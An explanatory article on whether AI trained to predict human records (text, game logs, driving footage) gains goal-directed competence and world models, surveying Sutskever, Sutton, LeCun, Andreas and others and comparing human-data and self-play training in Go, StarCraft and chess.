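# Prediction-First and Control-First AI: Whether Learning from Human Records Produces Goal-Directed Competence, and Whether Language Models Are World Models

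## Learning by prediction and learning by control

Artificial intelligence systems can be built prediction-first or control-first. Engineers train a prediction-first system to predict recorded data, such as text, and only afterwards adapt it to act. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as predictors. Engineers let a control-first system act from the start and train it on the consequences, as with a program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself. Researchers disagree about whether prediction yields knowledge that a system can use to change the world toward a goal, and about the sense in which a predictor of text contains a model of the world.

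### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define pretraining as the stage in which a model learns about language and the world by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token the author wrote there. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

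Engineers score the predictions with a loss. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next. Take the sentence "The glass fell and broke", count each word as one token, and suppose that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability given to it | −log P |
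|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| glass | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| fell | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| and | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| broke | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The average is 2.58, the same score as a model that splits its probability evenly among about 13 words at every step. Training gradually adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the average. If further training raises the probability of "broke" to 0.50, that word's term drops to 0.69 and the average to 2.44. The model learns to make different predictions after "glass fell" than after "cushion fell" because doing so lowers the loss, without anyone telling it that glass is brittle.

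Many kinds of knowledge lower the loss in this way. Jurafsky and Martin cite a sentence about the square root of 4, which a model needs some arithmetic to finish. They also cite "The professor said that he", from which a model may learn to associate professors with men. The loss does not separate facts about the world from the habits of people who write about it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) names two conditions that next-token prediction must meet to produce a model of the world. The text must contain enough information to determine the model, and the pressure to reduce loss must be strong enough to make the network learn it even when easier shortcuts are available. Neither condition is guaranteed, so how much of a world model prediction produces is an empirical question.

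### Copying an expert

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed, and any goal it was given, to its next action. Behavioural cloning obtains a policy by predicting an expert's recorded actions. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes the objective as maximising the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ, g), where aₜ is the expert's action, hₜ the history of observations and actions up to that point, g the task and π the policy. Apart from the averaging, this is the next-token loss with its sign reversed and actions in place of tokens.

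A learner driver who has watched thousands of hours of dashcam footage but never driven has learned from passive data, meaning records that the learner did not produce and could not influence. Text and game logs are also passive data. The footage shows how roads bend, how brake lights spread back through a queue, and how much earlier cars slow down in rain. But the camera points at the road, so the learner never sees the angle of the wheel or the pressure on the pedals. The footage also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had braked a second later. Most of it comes from competent drivers near the middle of their lane, so it rarely shows a car drifting toward the verge, and even more rarely shows the driver bringing it back.

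Adding a log of the wheel and pedals makes behavioural cloning possible but does not fill the other gaps, as an early self-driving project showed. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network took a camera image as input and learned to reproduce a human driver's steering. Because the human kept to the centre of the road, this driving alone would not have shown the network how to recover from an error. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each image in software to create 14 more, as if seen from positions the van had never occupied, and calculated the steering that would correct each one. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

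The remedy worked, but it relied on the engineer's knowledge of geometry to supply what the recordings lacked. Another failure was harder to foresee. ALVINN drove well along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, but swerved badly when driving the other way. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it relied mainly on the ditch, which had predicted the correct steering well during training but was now on the left.

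Zhu describes the recovery problem in general terms. A cloned policy trains on histories that the expert's actions produced, but runs on histories that its own actions produce. Suppose a driving policy makes a noticeable error in one second out of a hundred. It scores 99% on recorded footage because every test frame starts from wherever the expert had steered. On the road, its chance of driving a full minute without an error is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and each error takes the car somewhere less like the training data, where another error is more likely. Behavioural cloning also has no built-in way to outperform the people it copies.

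### Learning from consequences

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards for the outcomes of its own actions. If the learner driver is in a simulator, the state at a given moment includes the car's position and speed, the shape of the road, and the other traffic. An action is a movement of the wheel or pedals. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, say +1 for every second in the lane and −100 for a crash. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward over the whole drive.

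Nobody shows the learner a correct action, so it has to try things. The effects of a choice may arrive late, as when a car crashes because of a speed chosen five seconds earlier. But the learner gets experience that the dashcam didn't provide. When it drifts toward the verge, it finds out what drifting leads to and which corrections work.

The drawback of learning by control is the number of trials it takes. Zhu notes that many reinforcement learning methods need extensive trial and error, that real-world trials are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, and that accurate simulators are hard to build for tasks that involve physical contact or people. A driving system that starts with no knowledge may crash thousands of times before it learns to stay in its lane. Passive data are attractive because someone else has already gathered the experience.

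A reward signal alone does not make a system control-first, because engineers can run reinforcement learning on a fixed log of someone else's actions and rewards. A learner trained this way cannot try actions that are missing from the log.

### Two things called a world model

Much of the argument over language models slides between two meanings of "world model". The weaker is a state representation: information inside a network about how things stand now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn this into a test. Call the world W, the process that turns it into input data α, and the part of the network that turns input into internal activations f₁. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, applied to the activations, gives the same answer as a simple description φ applied to the world directly:

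φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W))).

In practice g is usually a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from the activations. The probe has to be simple, because a complex one might compute the quantity itself. For the model to count as learned, an equally simple function must also fail to recover the quantity from the raw input. Otherwise the quantity was already easy to read from the data. One example is a network that researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

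The stronger meaning, which planning requires, is a transition model, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ for any current state s and action a. Li and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns a camera image into a position on a floor plan. Suppose the robot is in the hall and its charging dock is in the kitchen. With a transition model, its software can compute where each sequence of commands would lead and how far that is from the dock. If the robot has four possible commands and plans three steps ahead, it can compare all 64 sequences without moving. It then executes the first command of the best sequence, takes a new image and replans. A model without a would give the same forecast whatever the robot did, so the robot couldn't use it to choose between commands.

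The same vacuum cleaner could have a state representation and no transition model. Its network might work out its position correctly, and a fixed rule might then turn position into movement, such as turning left in the hall. It might clean the flat for years, but if somebody moved the dock to the bedroom, nothing inside it could work out the new route. Li and colleagues cite reports of map-like representations in navigation agents whose designers gave them no model of the environment. Such a map is evidence of a world model only in the weaker sense. A system can also predict transitions without a state representation. A lookup table that lists the resulting board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe predicts the effect of any move without error, yet Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

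A predictor of change that ignores actions, P(s′ | s), lies between the two. Zhu points out that such a predictor averages over the actions the recorded people took. Suppose that 90% of recorded drivers brake before a certain wet bend, and that 99% of those who brake stay on the road, compared with 60% of those who don't. A perfect video predictor will put the chance of staying on the road at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95%. That forecast is right for the traffic as a whole but badly wrong for a driver who has decided not to brake. Recording whether each driver braked would help, except where a hidden cause, or confounder, influenced both the braking and the outcome.

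In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell cites a comparison by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier.

Unlike dashcam footage, text is full of passages where writers name actions and then describe the results. Zhu observes that when a document alternates between observations and actions, next-token prediction trains both a policy, which predicts the action, and a transition model, which predicts the observation that follows. The objective therefore does not rule out a transition model in a language model. Zhu adds that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

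The stronger meaning came first. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s the program SHRDLU answered questions about a handmade world of toy blocks. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, which did not scale to realistic settings. World models returned in reinforcement learning, where they were learned instead of made by hand. Around 1990 Sutton described Dyna, a family of designs that learn a world model while acting and use it to plan. Ha and Schmidhuber revived the term for deep neural networks in 2018.

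The term "world model" has since taken on more meanings. A survey called *World Models* (2026) still defines it as both a compact representation of the state and a model of how actions change that state. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), a company's account of its own field, applies the term to renderers, which produce images; simulators, which produce states; and planners, which produce actions. Researchers who look inside language models mostly use it for the state representation alone. Li and colleagues say that, under their own definition, the systems Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one.

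### Competence without desire

Goal-directed competence means reliably bringing about a stated outcome, including in situations absent from the training data. The definition concerns behaviour, so it does not depend on whether the system wants the outcome. A thermostat meets it over a tiny range, since it brings a room to 20 degrees even in weather that is new to it. Systems differ in how many outcomes they can bring about and in how wide a range of circumstances.

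Goal-directed competence is easy to confuse with goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett and measure how well the hypothesis that a system pursues some goal predicts what it does. If cheese is placed at random on the left or the right, a mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69 on their scale, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is no more accidental, even though it has no competence at getting cheese.

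Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a system uses the abilities it has. They divide its gain over random behaviour by the gain it would make if it used those abilities fully. A system with weak abilities can therefore score 1 and still fail the task. In tests they ran in March and April 2025, most models estimated the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Competence in the sense defined above depends only on how well a model builds the tower.

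*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural tests assume what goals and agents are, and tests of internal states depend on how one interprets those states. The argument is strongest when an observer must guess a system's goal. Researchers who state the outcome in advance avoid that guess, but they must still judge which situations are new to the system, and they can be wrong. For example, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than reported on programming problems that were not in its training data.

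### Why current models do not settle the question

Today's leading language models combine learning by prediction with learning by control. After pretraining comes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to a set of instructions. This is behavioural cloning with text as the action. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own attempts. In use, many models also run inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions.

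When such a system succeeds at a task, several explanations fit equally well. Zhu mentions recent studies that use GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots. A model that succeeds at this may have learned a usable transition model from text, with later training only teaching it to apply that knowledge. Alternatively, the skill may have come largely from reinforcement learning, or the harness may have turned a hard control problem into an easy description problem. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from a success rate, but they can do so at least in part by comparing a base model with the same model after reinforcement learning, training a system with no human records, or probing a network trained only to predict.

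## What each side of the dispute argues

Both sides agree that language models predict text well, but they disagree about what a network must learn to do so and whether a system that acts could use that knowledge.

### Modelling the source of the text

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for prediction to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...". *Predicting the next word leads to real understanding* recounts one of his examples, a detective novel that breaks off just before the criminal's name. Grammar narrows the next word to a name, but choosing the right name requires understanding the plot. The argument has three premises, each open to an objection.

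1. *Text bears the marks of whatever produced it, including people's thoughts and events in the world.* It bears only the marks that somebody wrote down. In a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, of November 2025, Sutskever himself described pretraining data as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", and a projection loses information.
2. *Predicting those marks well requires a model of what made them.* Millière and Buckner's doubt about weak pressure and easy shortcuts applies here. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A network that solves the crime, instead of guessing evenly, lowers its average loss on the book by 2.3/100,000, or 0.000023. The pressure from that one word is tiny, although the same skill pays off in other texts. A shortcut such as always suspecting the least likely character would capture part of the gain.
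3. *A network with such a model can go beyond the people in its data.* Sutskever suggested asking it what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. Patel wondered where the insight would come from. By November 2025 Sutskever was saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises for programming contests for 10,000 hours and makes a worse career than one who practised for 100. But he was describing models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and he thought that stage might be partly to blame.

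### Writers and characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a narrower claim, which concerns the people who write text.

1. *Most documents come from a writer whose beliefs and aims hang together, at least while writing.* Andreas grants that some text comes from automated processes or has no particular intention behind it.
2. *A network that predicts well infers those beliefs and aims from the text so far.* The inference is often partial or wrong. Andreas notes that models stumble over negation, and that the evidence shows only "narrow slices" of belief that suit specific tasks.
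3. *What the network infers then steers what it writes.* Steering cannot supply missing knowledge. TruthfulQA is a set of questions to which the commonest answer online is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to less than 20%. Even as Professor Smith, the model got 42% wrong.

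Andreas illustrates the mechanism with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions by one author and does not state the author's type. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a network that recognises a type A author can give the next proposition twice the probability it has across the whole encyclopedia. This lowers the loss by 0.69 per proposition, so training favours recognising the author.

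Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles about a toy world, written by different types of author. A linear probe recovered the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it generated type A propositions 89% of the time. But the network as a whole did not represent the toy world consistently, and nothing in its training indicated which propositions were true. The experiment is therefore evidence that a predictor can model writers, but it does not show that the predictor models what they write about.

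Andreas cites a study in which researchers edited a network's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the network then never produced an instruction to pour from it. But he thought in 2022 that language models lacked long-term memory, planning, and continuous perception and control. He valued text pretraining because it prepares models for interactive training, which would otherwise take years of human attention.

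Researchers in AI alignment developed a related position, the simulator view, which separates the network from the characters in the text it produces.

1. *Pretraining rewards accurate prediction and no other outcome.* During pretraining the network's guesses never change the text it sees next, so it has no result to aim for. This stops being true once developers add reinforcement learning.
2. *Recorded text contains people with all sorts of goals and all degrees of skill, and a good predictor must be able to continue any of them.* It must follow a weak chess player's blunders with more blunders. The range may still be too narrow, since few texts record the thinking of someone who does what nobody has done before.
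3. *The network is therefore like a law of physics, and its characters are like the things that move under that law.* Gravity applies exactly, whereas the network only approximates its source. A character can plan no better than the network computes.

On this view, one prompt can make the network simulate a character who pursues a goal, and the next can make it simulate that character's opponent. The network itself pursues neither character's goal. A lower loss makes the simulations more accurate, but it does not necessarily make the simulated characters more competent.

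### Learning from what happens

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and the designer of Dyna, rejects most of this. He gave three reasons in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*.

1. *Imitating people is not modelling the world.* Language models, Sutton said, can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replied that nobody could emulate so much text without a world model. A more specific reply is Zhu's point that text often records the results of actions, which makes a predictor of laboratory reports partly a predictor of the samples.
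2. *Without a goal no action is right or wrong, so there is nothing to check knowledge against.* Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal. Sutton answered that it doesn't count, because predicting tokens does not influence them. But a forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster wants nothing. Sutton says later in the interview that an agent's transition model is "not learned from reward" but from seeing what its actions led to. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes a similar point: a learner that only reduces prediction error still acquires a generative model of the world, because it has to compress its data. Sutton's premise tells against using a base model as a policy more than against its having a world model.
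3. *A language model does not learn from surprise.* When a user's reply is unexpected, the weights stay as they were. Patel pointed to models that notice halfway through a mathematics problem that their approach is failing and try another. Sutton wants a lasting change. Pretraining does make one at every surprising token, so his complaint is really about developers who freeze the weights afterwards.

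Patel kept asking why developers could not start from a language model and add experience later. Sutton conceded that nothing in principle rules this out, but based his case on history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that methods that scale with computation repeatedly overtake methods built on human knowledge. He suspects that researchers become attached to that knowledge, though he calls this speculation.

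Earlier that year, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) had based their argument on the limits of human data. David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, where self-play overtook learning from human games.

1. *Useful human data are running out, and they cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made.* A discovery may nonetheless follow from recorded facts that nobody has yet combined. The premise is stronger for an experiment nobody has run than for a theorem.
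2. *Human judges put a ceiling on performance.* If an expert scores a plan before anyone tries it, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks. Nothing stops developers from applying such rewards to a model that began as a predictor.
3. *Only contact with the world corrects inherited mistakes.* A machine trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Without such contact it becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Written records do include the experiments that overturned old theories, but only after somebody has done them.

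Their own example, AlphaProof, supports both sides. This DeepMind system, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It supports the control-first side because experience supplied a thousand times as many proofs as people did, and the prediction-first side because the system started from human proofs.

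By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and was conceding more. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and estimated that fluent language use is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, as long as learning continues afterwards.

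The remaining disagreement is mostly about that continuation. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so no stock of knowledge, human or synthetic, can prepare an agent for the particular part of the world it ends up in. Updating today's networks on one new example at a time tends to destroy what they already know. Sutton and Javed propose giving each weight its own learned rate of change and steadily adding new random units. Javed doubts that anyone could add this to an existing model, because a network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning.

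### Predicting the right thing

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Meta until 2025, accepts that prediction can teach a machine about the world. His objection is to predicting words. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns an observation xₜ into an abstract state sₜ = E(xₜ), and a predictor P estimates the next state from the present one and an action:

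ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

Training reduces the distance between ŝₜ₊₁ and E(xₜ₊₁). An encoder for driving can then ignore the fluttering of roadside leaves, which is unpredictable and irrelevant to driving. Designers must also prevent the encoder from giving every scene the same state, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To act, the system chooses the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost, as the robot vacuum cleaner did.

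1. *Text holds too little information about the physical world.* In talks LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, that comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text that trains a large language model. Raw bytes are a poor measure, since one moment of vision largely repeats the last, whereas writers have already picked out what matters. LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition to find structure.
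2. *A machine should predict abstract states and leave out the detail.* Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, objects that LeCun confuses the interface with the representation: a network can take in and put out tokens while its activations hold an abstract state. Besides, text seldom mentions the leaves, so the complaint about detail applies more to video.
3. *Acting well requires a search for actions that meet an objective.* Dubois answers that models which write out intermediate reasoning already look further ahead. LeCun also argues that small errors accumulate over a long output, much as they did for the cloned driver.

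The 2022 proposal left open how far better prediction of abstract states would lead to better plans. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that links the error in JEPA pretraining to planning regret, the amount by which the resulting plan falls short of the best one. An abstract state with too few dimensions cannot describe the situation, but more dimensions take more data to learn. In the paper's experiments, predicting abstract states held up better than predicting raw inputs when observations were unpredictable or the planning was hard. This strengthens LeCun's case against predicting pixels, but it has little bearing on language models because the theory assumes training data that record the actions.

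### The kitten in the gondola

A different objection to passive data comes from biology. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, which they kept in the dark except for about three hours a day in a carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and its movements swung a gondola that carried the other, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when lowered toward a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens did not do these things reliably.

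Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues draw a similar lesson for language models in a 2024 paper on "passive AI". They work within active inference, a theory of the brain. According to *Active inference goes to school*, an organism has a generative model of the causes of its sensations and expects to stay in states that keep it alive, such as a body temperature of about 37 degrees. When its sensations don't match its predictions, it can revise the predictions or act, for instance by moving into the shade.

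1. *Animals learn what things are by learning what they can do with them.* The kittens support this for guiding a paw by sight. They are weaker evidence about abstract knowledge, much of which people get from others.
2. *Language models learn without acting.* So did the passengers, but they had no record of the walkers' leg movements, whereas text does record actions.
3. *A model without a history of action therefore lacks the grounding that gives words their meaning.* After two days of free movement in a lit room, the passengers behaved normally. Their deficit was real, but a little experience of their own repaired it, which is roughly what defenders of pretraining expect.

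This theory is closer to the simulator view than the argument suggests. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* matches the simulator to a generative model, and predictive loss to the minimisation of prediction error. Pretraining reduces error only by improving the model's predictions, whereas the theory also allows an agent to reduce it by changing the world to fit them.

### A difference of degree

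Dubois, in a draft opinion paper, denies that language models and world models are different kinds of thing.

1. *A world model consists of states, actions and a rule for transitions, and a language model has all three.* The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends the token to the text. Defined this way, though, the transition is trivial and concerns only text. Dubois acknowledges that everything of interest is in the policy that picks the token.
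2. *A series of small steps leads from next-token prediction to JEPA.* A network can predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, all from ordinary text. The final step is much bigger, as Dubois says. It requires records of which action led to which observation, and he estimates about 10⁹ of these against 10¹³ tokens of text.

His spectrum therefore has a gap where actions in the world enter, which is where Sutton and LeCun say language models fall short.

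On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation learning as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. The mathematics partly supports this description. Suppose a model samples a token from its own predictions and earns a reward of 1 if it matches the recorded token and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the recorded token. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so at each token both methods push the weights in the same direction, but by different amounts. However, the model's own choices determine what it sees next only in longer episodes.

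### Claims that experiments can test

The arguments turn on four claims about networks that have only learned to predict. A network could satisfy one and fail the next.

1. *Predictors represent state.* Sutskever, Andreas and Dubois all need some version of this, and researchers can test it with probes. Sutton could accept it, because his objection is about forecasting what an action will lead to.
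2. *The representation is coherent.* Its parts must fit together into one possible world. If two orders of moves lead to the same chess position, for example, the network should treat the same continuations as legal after both. Sutskever's argument implies this for a good enough predictor, while Andreas expects coherence only within a document.
3. *The representation supports intervention.* The network must correctly forecast the result of an action that the recorded people would not have taken in that situation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy places above forecasting what usually follows. Sutton and LeCun deny that predicting text provides this. Sutskever's imaginary person of great insight depends on it.
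4. *The representation yields action without further training.* A base model with a goal in its prompt would have to reach that goal. The simulator view allows for this as far as the network can produce a competent character, and Sutton rejects it. Patel and Andreas can do without it. They need only show that a pretrained network learns from experience faster than one that starts from nothing.

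## Go, StarCraft and chess: human game records against self-play

Games allow a direct comparison of the two routes because researchers have tried both on the same task and can measure both by games won.

### Go

Two players of Go take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and the one who controls more of it wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, whose training began with prediction. A network learned to predict the human player's next move from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against earlier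 versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

In matches, AlphaGo combined its networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. At every step of a simulated line, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P/(1 + N).

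Q is the average result of the lines that began with that move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and P is the probability that a network gives it. P therefore determines which moves the search tries first. The imitation network worked better as the source of P than the copy trained by reinforcement learning, even though the copy could beat it. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on one. The copy was, however, the better basis for judging who was winning.

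AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe, was control-first. It had the rules but no human games, and began by playing at random. In each position the network gives move probabilities p and a forecast v of the winner. The search uses both and returns improved probabilities π, and the program plays a move drawn from π. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

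(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term is then 1.14, and it falls to 0.80 if the network learns to match the search. This is the loss of behavioural cloning with the search in the expert's place. So AlphaGo Zero also learned by prediction, but the expert it copied improved whenever the network did, while a collection of human games stays as good as the people who played them.

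After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a commentary on the research paper of the same name, gives Elo ratings of 3,739 for the older version and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. A reader commented there that AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 8,000 years.

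AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score overstates the disadvantage of starting from human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search than its opponent. The researchers made a closer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better. But the self-taught player was much stronger overall and beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training, according to the researchers, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

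### Why the better predictor can lose

Suppose that professionals in some position choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, and that A leads to a win in 48% of games and B in 55%. A network that predicts A will match the professionals' choice more often than one that predicts B, even though playing B would win more games. The prediction loss rewards agreement with the professionals even when they are mistaken.

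Among programs that imitate human players, those that predict human moves better also play better. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in prediction accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger. But once a program starts finding moves that people miss, playing better no longer means predicting people better. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that no version of Leela, an open-source chess engine trained by self-play, matched human moves more than 46% of the time. One strong version matched 40%, whether the people were rated 1100 or 1900. Networks trained on human games do better. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which tested on a different set of games, Maia predicted 51.6% of human moves and Allie predicted 55.7%.

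But looking ahead can also make a program play more like a human. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added tree search to networks trained on human games of chess and Go. Most of the search settings tested improved both the prediction of human moves and the win rate, and some won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. This is probably because people look ahead too, so a model of them is incomplete without it. The result fits Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the data. Here the data came from human players, though, and a perfect model of a human Go player would lose to AlphaGo Zero.

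### StarCraft and the exploration problem

StarCraft II is a video game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base, with much of the map hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that AlphaStar was first trained to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, which is near the bottom of the range it had copied. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8%.

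To find out what the human data contributed, they trained versions that used it in different ways:

| Use of human data | Test rating (Elo) |
|---|---|
| None: reinforcement learning from scratch | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

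On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game is rated 418, so the version without human data was worse than an opponent meant for beginners. When training started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Keeping the policy close to human play while it learned produced larger gains. Vinyals and colleagues call the human data critical, but their tests used one map, one match-up and limited training, so they do not prove that learning from scratch must always fail.

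Learning from scratch fails in StarCraft because a learner can only reinforce what it happens to try. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. Suppose, far too generously, that a useful strategy needs only 20 correct decisions in a row and that an untrained policy gets each one right one time in ten. It would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. A policy that has learned from people and gets each decision right half the time would succeed about once in a million. DeepMind ran 16,000 games at a time for each learner, so the second policy would succeed after about 65 rounds of games and the first after about 6 × 10¹⁵ rounds.

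A policy that tries a strategy and executes it badly can also do worse than one that never tries it. Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training leads it to stop building them. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to build them and use them well in the same game, before it had any reason to do either. Human records include games in which players do both.

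Self-play had a second weakness in StarCraft. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so a learner that only plays its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind addressed this with a league of opponents that included old versions and specialists trained to find weaknesses. Every member of the league started by imitating human play.

### Chess from an engine's evaluations

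Chess research has also used a third kind of training data, an engine's evaluations of positions from human games. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million games on the server Lichess. They had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after it, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They did not use the players' own choices of move. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the estimates, and it played the legal move it scored highest, without looking ahead.

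The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached 2299, while Stockfish, the engine it learned from, reached 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. A Leela network trained by self-play scored nearly the same without search, at 2318, although the two networks differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model trained on text, scored 1755.

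These data are passive, since the network never played a game in training. Unlike the dashcam footage, they cover actions that nobody took, including blunders that no player would make. In tests, a smaller network solved 83.3% of chess puzzles when trained on the values of all moves, compared with 65.7% when trained only on Stockfish's best move. Most of this advantage seems to come from the amount of data, since a typical position supplies about 30 values but only one best move. But this method requires an existing engine that can evaluate actions no one took, and Stockfish can do so only because the rules of chess determine exactly what position follows any move.

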